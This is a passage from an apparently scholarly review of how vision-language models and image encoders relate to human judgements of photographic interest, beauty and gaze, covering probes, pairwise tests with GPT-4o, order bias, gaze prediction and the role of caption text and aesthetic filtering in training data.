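
Christian and colleagues also tested whether the attention maps predict brain activity. They used brain scans of eight people, who each viewed between 907 and 1,000 photographs from a shared set, and used ridge regression to predict the response at each point on the brain's surface from the 196 attention weights. They expected the best predictions in parietal cortex, which helps prioritize places in view, but predictions were weakest there and better in areas that process visual features and objects. In this test, models with a CNN encoder predicted responses better, and the choice of decoder had no overall effect. In the earliest visual areas, a map of edges predicted responses better than the captioning models' weights did. Participants had to look at the middle of each photograph while they judged whether they had seen it before, so the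 scans can't show how the brain chooses where to look next.

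## What models answer when asked what people like or look at

Because a VLM writes text, researchers can ask it the same questions they ask people, such as which of two photographs is more interesting or where in a scene they would look. This requires no fitting to human scores, and it tests what the model does with a picture, whereas probes and attention weights show what a researcher can extract from the network. However, the answers also depend on the wording of the question, the order of the pictures and the model's post-training.

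### GPT-4o and the Flickr photographs

Abdullahu and Grabner put their two questions about Flickr photographs to several models and to online workers. Asking about one photograph at a time revealed very little, because both the models and the workers called nearly every photograph interesting. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the majority of workers on 92.9% of the 1,000 photographs, but a program that always answered "yes" would have done better. Where at least four of the five workers agreed, that program would have matched them on 99.9% of photographs, compared with 93.6% for GPT-4o.

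The 2,500 pairs are more informative. At least four of the five workers agreed on 56.3% of them. If the workers had chosen by coin flip, the expected figure would be 37.5%, because 12 of the 32 possible patterns of five answers are unanimous or split four to one.

The workers' level of agreement can be used to estimate roughly how often a sixth worker would have sided with the majority of the five. The observed agreement is about what we would expect if each worker had a 70% chance of choosing the more popular photograph in every pair. The majority would then favour that photograph in about 84% of pairs, and a sixth worker would side with the majority in about 64% of pairs (0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.16 = 0.64). If we assume instead that some pairs were toss-ups and the rest unanimous, the estimate is 65%, so it hardly depends on the assumption.

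GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the five workers on 66.2% of pairs, about as often as another worker would. The rate was 73.8% on pairs where at least four workers agreed and 56.5% on the rest.

These percentages leave out many pairs. Abdullahu and Grabner showed GPT-4o every pair in both orders, and for 36% of them it chose whichever photograph came second. They dropped these pairs and kept the other 1,599. An answer of "second" is right half the time if the order is random, so counting the dropped pairs as chance gives

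0.64 × 66.2% + 0.36 × 50% = 60.4%

This is somewhat below the estimate for a sixth worker. GPT-4o probably had little or no preference in the dropped pairs, so the order could easily change its answer. Leaving them out therefore makes the task easier, as does leaving out the pairs that the workers disagreed on.

Abdullahu and Grabner left two other models out of the comparison. Llama 3.2, from Meta, accepted only one image at a time, so they joined the two photographs into one. The model then sometimes chose the first photograph but gave a reason that described the second. DeepSeek-VL2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made similar mistakes.

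### How GPT-4o compares with other predictors

Abdullahu and Grabner compared GPT-4o with several other methods of choosing between two photographs, using the pairs on which at least four workers agreed. The other methods included the CI model, which predicts how many Flickr users favour a kind of picture; VILA, the aesthetic model trained on users' comments; and the photographs' counts of views, favourites and comments on Flickr.

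Another method used CLIP with written prompts. GPT-4o wrote 500 descriptions of interesting images, and the researchers kept 250 after removing near-duplicates. They averaged the CLIP vectors of these descriptions and scored each photograph by its similarity to the average. The last column of the table covers a separate set of frames from film trailers.

| Method | Agreement with people, Flickr | Agreement with GPT-4o, Flickr | Agreement with people, film trailers |
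|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | – | 60.1% |
| CI model | 69.6% | 67.6% | 44.6% |
| Aesthetic model (VILA) | 68.3% | 75.1% | 59.8% |
| Number of comments | 68.0% | 74.8% | – |
| Number of favourites | 66.4% | 74.0% | – |
| Number of views | 61.7% | 63.9% | – |
| CLIP with written prompts | 60.3% | 60.9% | 37.6% |
| Memorability model | 35.5% | 39.1% | 54.3% |

GPT-4o has the highest agreement with people on Flickr photographs, but its four-point lead over the CI model depends on how the dropped pairs are counted. If the order bias was equally common among the pairs that workers agreed on, scoring the dropped pairs at chance would lower its agreement from 73.8% to about 65%. The other methods score each photograph separately, so they have no order bias. They might also do worse on the dropped pairs, but Abdullahu and Grabner don't report those results.

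VILA agreed with GPT-4o more often than with people, and so did the counts of comments and favourites. This may be because GPT-4o's answers are less noisy and therefore easier to predict. It made the same choice in at least four of five runs for 95.5% of pairs. But the CI model agreed slightly less with GPT-4o than with people, which noise alone can't explain. GPT-4o's choices seem to follow conventional photographic quality more closely than the workers' did.

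Agreement also varied with the subject. When the researchers grouped the photographs by GPT-4o's descriptions of them, agreement was 82% for a group of perched birds and flowers but only 40% for a group of guitarists on stage. In one pair, all five workers preferred a photograph of a bird, while GPT-4o chose one of an insect and cited the insect's intricate design. The insect was a metal sculpture, which the workers may not have noticed at a glance.

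On the film trailers, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell to 60.1%, almost the same as VILA's. Abdullahu and Grabner point out that many of the frames are dark or completely black, and that following a trailer requires context that single frames don't provide. CLIP with written prompts did worse than chance, partly because it gave black frames high scores. The descriptions it relies on often mention things like sunsets, hot air balloons and cats playing chess, so they are unlikely to help much in choosing between two dim film frames. A linear model fitted to people's choices reached only 59.3%, which suggests that people's preferences among these frames are hard to predict by any method.

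Abdullahu and Grabner also told GPT-4o that it was a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and aged either 25 to 34 or 45 to 54. With stereotyped pictures, such as a blue car and a pink flower, its answers changed with the stated gender. With ordinary photographs, all eight descriptions produced identical choices, but only for the 116 of 500 pairs that remained after the researchers again removed those with an order bias. GPT-4o probably had the strongest preferences on the remaining pairs, so a change of persona was least likely to affect them.

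### Newer models and other kinds of picture

Later tests mostly concern beauty, design or quality rather than interest. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 511 Japanese-speaking participants. Participants rated the beauty of photographs from a set of 347 on a nine-point scale, with at least 12 raters per photograph.

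A model's rating was closer to a typical participant's rating than another participant's was. This result depends as much on people as on the models, because individuals disagree a lot and an answer near the average avoids the extremes. The average of all participants' ratings of the photograph was closer still, though it includes the participant's own rating. Abe and colleagues conclude that the models approximate the population average rather than any particular person's taste.

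The models were also too generous. Abe and colleagues fitted a line to the average ratings:

average model rating = 0.97 × average human rating + 1.36

So a photograph that people rate 5 would get about 6.2 from the models. Because the slope is close to 1, the models' ratings rise about as fast as people's, and subtracting a constant would remove most of the excess. A correlation would not reveal this constant error.

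Newer models agree moderately with people on several other kinds of picture. *VIF-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.57 and a rank correlation of 0.63 between people's and OpenAI's GPT-5's ratings of the visual quality of 168 computer-generated images. *AUV-Bench* (2026) tests much more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on screen designs for apps and websites. Their scores also agree moderately with those of professional designers.

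*VIF-Bench* offers a second hint that models favour conventional quality more than people do. Its human ratings correlate at 0.497 with the second version of the LAION Aesthetic Predictor, a program that scores images. The models' ratings correlate more strongly with the predictor, at 0.680 for GPT-5, 0.640 for Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.551 for Gemini. Noise in the human ratings may account for some of the gap, since noise weakens correlations.

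Low-level features could also produce agreement without any shared judgement. For example, people and models might both give high ratings to detailed pictures. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) tested this for ratings of creativity rather than beauty, using edge density to measure visual complexity and controlling for it. For AI-generated images, the correlations between models and people hardly changed, at 0.56 to 0.67. For hand-drawn sketches, they fell to between 0.17 and 0.56 depending on the model, so some of the apparent agreement about sketches came from visual complexity.

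Subject matter is harder to rule out. Abdullahu and Grabner paired their photographs at random, so most pairs would differ in what they show, and a model could do fairly well by preferring landscapes to people in rooms. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prevented this in *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* by using series of nearly identical images, such as burst photographs of one scene. They removed pairs that ten trained annotators could not clearly tell apart in quality. VILA chose the better photograph in 62.5% of pairs from the natural series, and Q-Align, a VLM-based scorer trained on ratings, did so in 71.1%. These are specialised systems, so we can't infer how GPT-4o would perform, but the results show that choosing between two subjects is a different skill from choosing the better of two similar shots.

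Models also have difficulty identifying what is wrong with a picture. In *AUV-Bench*, they could often tell which version of a screen design someone had spoiled, but the best model gave a full diagnosis, including the principle violated and the location of the fault, in only 24.7% of cases. *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026) found a similar gap in GPT-5, which had an accuracy of 72.5% on aesthetic judgement questions but scored below 0.20 when it had to mark the faulty area. Models that reason at length before they answer did no better than the others.

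Models also critique photographs differently from people. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared critiques by nine models, including GPT-5.5, with those people had posted under 1,227 photographs on a Reddit forum. Two human annotators and four language models rated how similar the critiques were in substance on a scale from 1 to 5. Every model averaged between 1.81 and 2.59, close to "mostly different". People commented on a few aspects of each photograph, while the models covered nearly every aspect, even when told to keep to human length. The paper treats this selectivity as a part of human criticism that models lack. The difference could also be one of style, since a model might rank the photographs as people do and still write exhaustive comments.

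*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) gives another reason not to infer from similar scores that models and people judge images on the same basis. The models' overall ratings of generated images matched people's well, but particular attributes of the images influenced the two sets of ratings differently. The models also failed simple tests of anatomy, style and aesthetics that people found easy.

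The order bias also persists. *TASTE* (2026) measured it in six VLMs that compared graphic designs. The rate of bias ranged from 28% to 79% when the models judged which design was preferable, and from 37% to 91% when they judged colour harmony. Any score from a pairwise test therefore depends on whether the researchers showed both orders and how they handled contradictory answers.

### Asking models where they would look

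A model's answer about gaze also differs from its attention weights, because the model has to name places in the picture. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested such answers with 4,887 photographs and two openly available VLMs, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Ten people had searched each scene for an object, such as a bottle or a sink, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Another ten had viewed the same scenes freely to prepare for a memory test.

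Zhang gave the models similar instructions. In the search task, a model had to point to the object if it was clearly visible and otherwise list the places it would examine. In the free-viewing task, it had to list the places it would naturally look at while studying the scene. Zhang collected 20 answers for each image and instruction, kept up to five points from each answer, and blurred the points into a map. Zhang then compared this map with one made in the same way from people's fixations.

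If the models only pointed at whatever stands out, the instruction would make little difference. Zhang therefore checked whether search answers match search fixations better and free-viewing answers match free-viewing fixations better. The table shows the average correlations for the answers and the attention weights.

| Model and its instruction | Answers, human search | Answers, human free viewing | Weights, human search | Weights, human free viewing |
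|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object present** | | | | |
| Qwen, search | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Qwen, free viewing | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, search | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, free viewing | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| **Object absent** | | | | |
| Qwen, search | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Qwen, free viewing | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, search | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
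| Gemma, free viewing | 0.27 | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

The crossover appears in every case, but scenes without the object are the stricter test. If a photograph contains a stop sign, people searching for it soon look at it and the model points to it, so the high correlation of 0.73 may show only that the model can locate a stop sign. If the picture has no bottle, the model has to pick places where one would plausibly be, such as a table or the space behind some plates. Qwen's search answers still correlated at 0.45 with the fixations of people searching for the missing object, and at 0.19 with those of people viewing the same scene freely.

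Centre bias may explain part of the free-viewing result. People's fixations were closer to the middle during free viewing than during search, and the models' free-viewing points also favoured the middle. A model that pointed to the middle whenever the task was to memorise a scene would match free viewing better than search. The models' search points had no such bias, so the search result is stronger evidence that their points depend on the goal.

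It is less clear how specific the search answers are to the missing object. A model might list tables and shelves for almost any missing object, and people might look there during almost any search. Researchers could measure how much of the match depends on the object named by asking the model about a different missing object in the same scene and comparing its answers with the original fixations.

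### Why answers matched gaze better than weights

The attention weights Zhang extracted from the models also produced the crossover, but they generally matched gaze less well than the models' answers did. Zhang took the weights from a single pass over the prompt, before the model wrote anything. For search, Zhang measured how strongly the model weighted each part of the picture when it processed the object's name, then subtracted the weights for the rest of the prompt. A model's answer comes after further processing and, in Qwen's case, a long passage of written reasoning.

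This difference should matter most when the object is absent, because the word "bottle" then has no matching bottle in the picture. The scores fit that explanation. In Gemma's search task, the weights scored slightly below the answers when the object was present (0.63 against 0.70) but far below them when it was absent (0.15 against 0.40). Qwen's reasoning often stated that the object was missing and then went through places where it might be. The useful information may therefore emerge only as the model works out its answer, though Zhang did not test this directly and warns that written reasoning need not reflect the underlying computation.

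The choice of weights also affected the result. Zhang used 54 separate pilot images to select the layers that best matched human fixations. No broad range of layers did so for free viewing, so Zhang used a single layer of each model and the weights for the word "remember". Gemma's low score of 0.13 on free viewing may be due more to a poor choice of word or layer than to a lack of information in the network.

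### Comparison with models trained on gaze

Zhang compares the answers with published scores for two programs that learned from eye-tracking data. DeepGaze II learned to predict where people look when viewing images freely, and the other program learned from fixations in the collection Zhang used.

| Predictor | Search, object present | Search, object absent | Free viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
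| Gemma, answers | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42–0.43 |
| DeepGaze II | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Program trained on this collection | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The VLMs easily beat DeepGaze II in search, as expected, since DeepGaze II takes no account of what the viewer is looking for. All three perform about as well as each other in free viewing, the task DeepGaze II was trained on. The program trained on the same collection does better than both VLMs in free viewing and in searches for absent objects, so training on gaze still helps when the answer isn't simply the location of a visible object. Zhang calls for a more systematic comparison because the published scores come from an earlier study.

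The answers predicted where people looked but did not reproduce the order in which they looked. During search, the order of a model's points matched the order of human fixations hardly better than a random shuffle of the same points. In free viewing, there was a small match. Such weak matches in order are reasonable for a system that processes the whole picture at once.

Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, asked GPT-4o and three other models to predict gaze directly. Ten students viewed 33 images of streets, corridors and other places, some containing hazards. GPT-4o's predicted maps had a correlation of 0.515 with the students' average gaze maps. The correlation was 0.571 for Gemini Pro and 0.425 for Claude, the lowest of the four models.

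The small sample limits what this result can show, and so does the prompt. It told the models to give high weights to faces, people, vehicles, hazards and readable text, and to favour the centre slightly. The researchers had already supplied much of what is known about human gaze, so the models only had to find those things in the picture. Wang and Vallejo also report no score for a plain centre map, so it is unclear how much the models added to it. Zhang's prompts don't list what to look for, which makes the match with gaze in that study more informative.

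### What answers show that probes do not

A model's answer shows that it can use information to make a judgement, whereas a probe shows only that the model contains the information. The probe learns how that information relates to human scores from a set of scored images. GPT-4o was given no such examples when it chose between photographs, so any connection it made between a picture and people's interest came from its own training.

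That connection could still be simple, since a model might recognise a sunset and give the usual answer about sunsets without any finer judgement of the photograph. The CLIP method based on GPT-4o's descriptions agreed with people on 60.3% of pairs, which suggests how well such general ideas can predict people's choices. A good answer therefore doesn't show that the model represents interest or beauty as a distinct property of images.

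A poor answer is even weaker evidence that a model lacks the information. In Ryu and Yanaka's experiments, Qwen3-VL's written scores for artworks matched people's ratings much less closely than the predictions of a probe on the same model did. The model's vectors evidently contained information that its written scores did not reflect.

Abdullahu and Grabner made a similar comparison for interest. They fitted a linear formula on CLIP vectors to half of the workers' choices, and it predicted 77.5% of the held-out choices. When they fitted the same formula to GPT-4o's choices instead, it predicted 73.4% of people's choices, only about four points lower. A formula fitted to people's choices on DINOv2 vectors reached 67.1%, so in this test the encoder mattered more than whether the choices used for fitting came from people or from GPT-4o.

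Post-training can affect answers directly, because it teaches a model what to write. Both of Zhang's models and GPT-4o were post-trained. Post-training might help a model express information it already had or teach it new preferences, and it could also discourage certain answers. Abe and colleagues asked their three models about bodily sensations as well as beauty. In people, higher beauty ratings went with stronger sensations in the upper abdomen. In most of the model conditions, beauty ratings showed no such relation and instead tended to fall as the reported sensations in the hands and feet rose.

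Abe and colleagues suggest that post-training may contribute to this difference. Anthropic has published principles for training Claude that favour responses least likely to imply that it has a body, preferences or feelings. But GPT-4o and Gemini also differed from people, so Anthropic's principles can't be the whole explanation. Text may also contain too little about internal sensations for a model to learn the human pattern. The measurements differed too, since people clicked on a picture of a body while the models assigned numbers to seven named parts.

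Researchers could separate these effects by giving the same pictures to one model before and after post-training. The earlier version might not follow instructions well, but it would still assign a probability to each possible next word. In a pairwise test, researchers could show each pair of pictures in both orders and compare the probabilities of "first" and "second". If the earlier version agreed with people as often as the finished one, post-training would not be needed to explain the agreement.

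## Where the signal could come from

Human taste could enter a VLM through post-training, but also through the captions people wrote, the photographs they took and the filters they built to select training images. The signal could also arise without any human judgement in the training, because people's preferences may follow properties that any network must represent to tell pictures apart. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different effects on a probe's results if developers changed the training data.

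### Praise and criticism in the text

Praise in captions can teach an encoder about beauty only if what people write about pictures agrees with how they rate them. Vera Nieto, Celona and Fernandez-Labrador (2022), in *Understanding Aesthetics with Language*, checked this on photography sites. They used a language model trained on tweets to estimate the probability that a comment is negative, neutral or positive, and turned the result into a score from 0 to 1:

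comment score = (p_neutral + 2 × p_positive) / 2

A comment with probabilities of 10% negative, 20% neutral and 70% positive scores 0.8. A photograph's average comment score had a rank correlation of 0.64 with its mean rating on AVA, and 0.61 on a smaller collection from a critique site. The positivity of free-text comments alone therefore captures a good part of the information in the ratings.

Most web captions, however, aren't critiques. The captions in LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.86 billion image-text pairs, come from the alternative text in websites' code (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*). In *VILA*, Ke, Ye and colleagues (2023) argue that such text contains so few opinions about beauty that general training dilutes them. They did not count evaluative words, but they trained the same model on different kinds of text.

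Ke and colleagues trained one version of their model on 650 million image-text pairs from LAION, another on 1.2 million comments on 212,585 AVA photographs, and a third on the pairs and then the comments. They then scored AVA photographs held out of training, once with prompts alone, as Hentschel and colleagues had done with CLIP, and once after fitting a small readout to people's ratings.

| Text used in training | Correlation with ratings, prompts alone | Correlation with ratings, fitted readout |
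|---|---|---|
| Web captions | 0.228 | 0.750 |
| Photographers' comments | 0.276 | 0.575 |
| Web captions, then comments | 0.663 | 0.774 |

The fitted readout is close to a linear probe. It leaves the encoder frozen and learns only a matrix H, which adjusts the image vector v before the comparison with w, the fixed vector for the phrase "good image":

score = (v + vH)·w / ‖v + vH‖

Because w is fixed, the numerator is a weighted sum of the numbers in v. The fraction differs from an ordinary probe only in that it divides this sum by v's length.

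Training on the comments raised the squared correlation from about 0.05 to 0.44 with prompts alone, but only from 0.56 to 0.60 with the fitted readout. So the encoder trained on web captions already held most of the information needed to predict the ratings, and the comments mainly taught the model to connect that information with words like "good". The small gain with the fitted readout may not come from the opinions in the comments, because this training also showed the encoder more than 200,000 photographs from the website that supplied the test pictures.

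The second row is also evidence against praise as the main source of the signal. The version trained only on comments learned from text full of judgements, yet its fitted readout performed worst. It also had only about 1/3,000 as many pictures to learn from, so this isn't a fair test of comments themselves. But the result suggests that a network needs broad visual training before it can learn much from aesthetic comments.

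The web captions in this experiment included some praise, so the first row doesn't show what an encoder would learn without it. Web text can also teach the link between words and appeal better than it did for this model, which scored 0.228. Hentschel and colleagues got 0.453 from CLIP with a single pair of phrases, though they had used ratings to choose the adjectives. The vision-only networks are stronger evidence that encoders don't depend on written praise, because they predict beauty ratings without any text.

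A complete VLM has another textual source, because its language model also learns from text without pictures. What people write about sunsets in that text, for example, could shape the model's answers regardless of what its image encoder learned from captions.

### What photographers choose to show

People point the camera at things they like, wait for better light, delete the failed shots and post the rest. A training set of such photographs reflects their preferences even if it contains no text.

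Vera Nieto and colleagues give some idea of how strong these habits are. They collected about 74,000 photographs from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for criticism, and sorted them with trained classifiers. Landscapes were the largest of six subject categories, followed by pictures of people. About 30,000 photographs were long shots, and by far the most common composition placed the main subject in the centre.

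It is less obvious how these choices would produce a vector that predicts beauty. A network that sees many landscapes may learn to represent light and distance in detail, which would help a probe. But the network can't compare the photos people kept with the ones they deleted, because the deleted ones aren't in its training data. Selection therefore explains why the network might have detailed representations of the kinds of picture people like, but the probe still has to learn from ratings which of those pictures they like best.

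If selection matters, an encoder trained on frames from cameras that nobody aimed should predict ratings worse than one trained on the same number of chosen photographs. The 24 networks that learned from indoor scenes predicted beauty relatively poorly, but their training pictures also lacked variety, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

Selection could also produce some of the match between attention weights and gaze. If the main subject is usually in the middle of the image, a network can benefit from weighting the middle heavily. Its weights would then match viewers' centre bias even if it had learned nothing about eye movements.

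### Subject matter

The simplest explanation, already raised for the CI score, is that any good recogniser represents an image's subject, and the probe learns from the human data which subjects people like.

If recognition is enough, training on category names should do nearly as well as training on captions. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of each of three networks in *CLIP Brings Better Features to Visual Aesthetics Learners*. The first version had learned to classify ImageNet pictures. The second had also been trained to reproduce CLIP's vectors for about three million unlabelled images. They then trained both versions on AVA's ratings.

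| Network | Rank correlation, ImageNet start | Rank correlation, after matching CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.661 | 0.679 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.659 | 0.690 |
| Swin-Base | 0.754 | 0.767 |

Matching CLIP improved every network, but by at most about three points, and part of the gain may come from the extra pictures. The difference between the small networks and Swin-Base is much larger. However, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all of each network's weights on the ratings, so a network could learn during this last stage what it had lacked before. Hentschel and colleagues compared frozen encoders and found a larger difference, about 11 points in favour of CLIP.

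Vera Nieto and colleagues found a sign that recognising content helps more on AVA than on other collections. They fitted a linear probe on a general-purpose vision transformer to predict how positive a photograph's comments were. The rank correlation was 0.570 on AVA, 0.172 on the Reddit photographs and 0.156 on the critique site. A version of the transformer trained for aesthetics did better on the Reddit photographs (0.250) and the critique site (0.228), but slightly worse on AVA. The researchers suggest that AVA may be biased towards content. Noise could also explain the gap, because an AVA photograph has about 14 comments on average and a Reddit photograph only three.

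The kind of subject alone can't be the full explanation, because probes also predicted beauty ratings within landscapes and within faces. Weather, distance, clutter and the direction of the light also help a network recognise a scene and tell it from others, and people may care about the same things. An explanation that includes these features fits most of the evidence from image encoders, including the success of networks trained without text.

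### Convergence between networks

Immertreu and colleagues mention a more ambitious possibility, the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks represent the world more similarly as they improve, even when trained on different data and for different purposes, because they all model the same reality. If human perception converges towards the same representation, a network might organise pictures by something like how interesting people find them, without learning this from people.

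Encoders with quite different training predict beauty about equally well, which gives the hypothesis some support. For example, ImageNet networks did so whether or not they were trained with category names. But the hypothesis also implies that better networks should be more like people. Fel and colleagues found that, beyond a certain accuracy, networks' maps of important pixels became less like human ones.

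The networks also have much of their training material in common. Most of them learned from photographs that people chose to take and share, so their agreement could come from those choices rather than from reality having only one good representation. A fair test would need networks trained on pictures that people had not selected. Immertreu and colleagues raise the idea of a single good representation only at the end of their discussion, and their experiments, which use one model and no brain recordings, don't test it.

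Even if networks converge, that alone doesn't explain why their shared representation contains information about appeal. The most likely reason is that appeal depends on the content of pictures, in which case convergence adds little to the previous explanation.

### Ratings that select the training images

Human ratings can also shape a network that is never given a score. The clearest case is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, whose history Taylor and colleagues reconstructed from code, data and an unlisted video. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, built it in 2022 to select attractive pictures from LAION-5B. The predictor is in effect a linear probe that passes a picture's CLIP vector through linear layers and returns a score from 1 to 10.

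Schuhmann fitted it to three collections of ratings:

| Collection | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Members of a photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

For about 40% of the images, the score usually reflects one person's opinion. Schuhmann explains in the video that he chose the predictor's design and the mix of ratings by looking at the results and following his own taste.

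LAION released the roughly 1.2 billion English-captioned pictures that scored at least 4.5, along with smaller sets that had higher cutoffs. The strictest set has about 625,000 pictures, all with scores of 6.5 or more. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures from these sets, and other developers have used the predictor to select images for their own collections.

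If a network is trained on pictures chosen by a probe fitted to ratings, a new probe's success at predicting ratings from that network is partly circular. This filtering can't have affected the results for OpenAI's original CLIP on AVA and OASIS, because the predictor needs CLIP's vectors and so must have been built after CLIP. Encoders released after 2022 could have learned from filtered pictures, but Taylor and colleagues document the predictor's use for image generators, not for VLMs.

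The aesthetic filter changes the images a network would be trained on. Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 artworks and found that cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored above 6.5. No abstract painting scored that high. In the web data, the stricter selection contained more pictures from sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work. Those sites probably also caption their pictures differently, so the filter may change the text as well as the images.

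Filtering training data for attractive pictures does not necessarily make beauty easier to detect from a network's features, because it removes most of the poor pictures and with them the contrast between good and bad. A network trained only on attractive pictures might distinguish them from one another very well, or it might lack features that mark a picture as ugly.

Vaguer filters raise the same problem. Ke and colleagues removed LAION pairs with "poor image content" before VILA's general training, and that step may already involve judging quality.

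### What Qwen3-VL's developers disclose

This matters most for Qwen3-VL, because the main probing results come from it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the training data and names no collection of aesthetic ratings or aesthetic filter, but it does not rule out several of the possible routes.

The Qwen team started with the SigLIP-2 encoder and trained it further. The team then collected web images with captions, mostly in Chinese and English, and used an earlier Qwen model to rewrite the captions into fuller descriptions of objects, their attributes and their positions. The rewriting may have removed praise such as "gorgeous" from the original captions, kept it or added more. The team also excluded advertisements and clickbait from the web documents, a judgement about value but not about beauty.

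After the main training phase, the team trained on about 1.2 million examples of instructions and answers, two-thirds of them with images or video. It took some from open datasets and the web and generated others, but does not list the datasets. Some of these datasets could contain requests to rate a photograph. This is less likely because the team filtered out questions whose answers were not readily verifiable, which would probably have removed questions such as "How beautiful is this picture?"

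The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For open-ended or subjective questions, the team aimed to match human preferences for helpful, accurate and well-phrased answers. When fixed rules could not score an answer, another Qwen model scored it by comparing it with a reference answer. That model had its own post-training, so it could have indirectly passed human preferences on to Qwen3-VL, though these would concern answers more than pictures.

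The disclosure also matters for gaze because it shows that the team trained the model to mark objects with boxes and points, partly on public collections of human annotations. One of these, PixMo, contains pointing data. So when Zhang asked a Qwen3-VL model where it would look for an object, the model was using a skill it had been trained in.

### When "not trained on it" is true

The claim that a model captures human preference without being trained on it can be true, partly true or false, depending on which of these sources supplied the signal.

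| Source of the signal | Is the claim true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter and other visible content | Yes | The network learns to distinguish pictures, and ratings enter only with the probe |
| Convergence | Yes | People and networks arrive at similar representations separately |
| Photographers' choices | In a weak sense | Nobody rated the pictures, but preference decided which ones were available |
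| Praise in ordinary captions | In a weak sense | The network saw opinions about pictures, though no scores and no training goal based on them |
| Human preferences between answers | In a weak sense | People judged text about pictures, and their taste in pictures may have influenced them |
| An aesthetic filter | No, at one remove | People's ratings helped to choose the training images |
| Critiques or rating tasks | No | The network learned directly from judgements of pictures |

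Vision-only networks trained on unfiltered photographs have not been trained on human attention or aesthetic preference, except through photographers' choices. For CLIP, the same is true in a weak sense at best. Immertreu and colleagues' phrase "without explicit supervision" fairly describes what is known about Qwen3-VL, but it leaves open the possibility of implicit supervision. Outsiders can't confirm even the absence of explicit supervision, because the model's instruction data are unlisted.

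### An experiment to separate the sources

A simple first step would be to count evaluative words in the large caption collections. Taylor and colleagues already compared how often words for groups of people occur in LAION captions above and below the aesthetic predictor's cut-off. Counting words like "stunning" and "ugly" in the same way would show how much explicit praise and criticism an encoder can learn from, and whether aesthetic filtering increases the share of captions that contain it.

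To find out whether those words matter, researchers would have to retrain encoders. They could take one large set of photographs that had passed no aesthetic filter and train the same network on it in four ways:

1. with the original captions
2. with evaluative words deleted from the captions
3. with an equal number of neutral adjectives deleted instead
4. with no captions

The third version is needed because deleting any words leaves the network with less to learn from. If praise is an important source, the second version should predict ratings clearly less accurately than the third. If visible content is enough, all four versions should predict them about equally well.

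A second comparison would vary the pictures and leave the captions unchanged. One network would train on a random sample, and another on the same number of pictures that an aesthetic predictor scored highly. A third could train without captions on frames from cameras that nobody aimed, such as those on vehicles, and should be compared with the caption-free network from the first comparison. Each version would need several training runs.

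Filtering captions with word lists would not remove every judgement. "Wallpaper" and "dream holiday" also imply that someone likes the picture, and deleting "sunset" would remove content along with any implied praise. Rewriting the captions with a language model would catch more of these judgements, but might introduce the model's own preferences. The test is much easier to run on encoders alone, because the language model in a complete VLM would also have learned about beauty from other text.

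Two studies come close to testing whether evaluative words in captions matter. In the nine Facebook networks, replacing caption training with image-only training barely changed how well beauty ratings could be predicted. Ke and colleagues added text full of judgements, and the fitted probe improved only slightly. Deleting just the evaluative words should therefore make little difference to a probe. It could make a large difference to scores based on prompts, because a network trained without the word "beautiful" in its captions has no obvious way to learn which pictures the word applies to.

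## What a successful linear probe does and does not establish

Changing the training data would show where a probe's information comes from. It would not settle what follows when the probe works. Immertreu and colleagues ask whether AI systems "encode principles of human interest or merely exploit large-scale correlations", and they answer mainly with linear readouts. An argument that starts from a successful probe and ends with a model that is implicitly aligned with human taste needs four premises:

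1. A linear formula predicts people's scores from the model's vectors.
2. The vectors therefore represent what people respond to, such as beauty or interest.
3. The model uses this information when it judges or describes pictures.
4. The model therefore judges pictures as people do, or shares their preferences.

Each premise could be true while the next is false. Immertreu and colleagues assert the first two, but for the last they write only that their results hint at principles shared by brains and models.

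### What the probe itself contributes

Finding a direction for interest in Qwen3-VL-8B's last layer doesn't show that interest has a special place in the model. The layer's 4,096-dimensional space can hold 4,096 directions at right angles to one another and vastly more that are nearly so, since two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. It can therefore hold a separate direction for almost any property in which pictures differ, and the human scores determine which one the probe finds.

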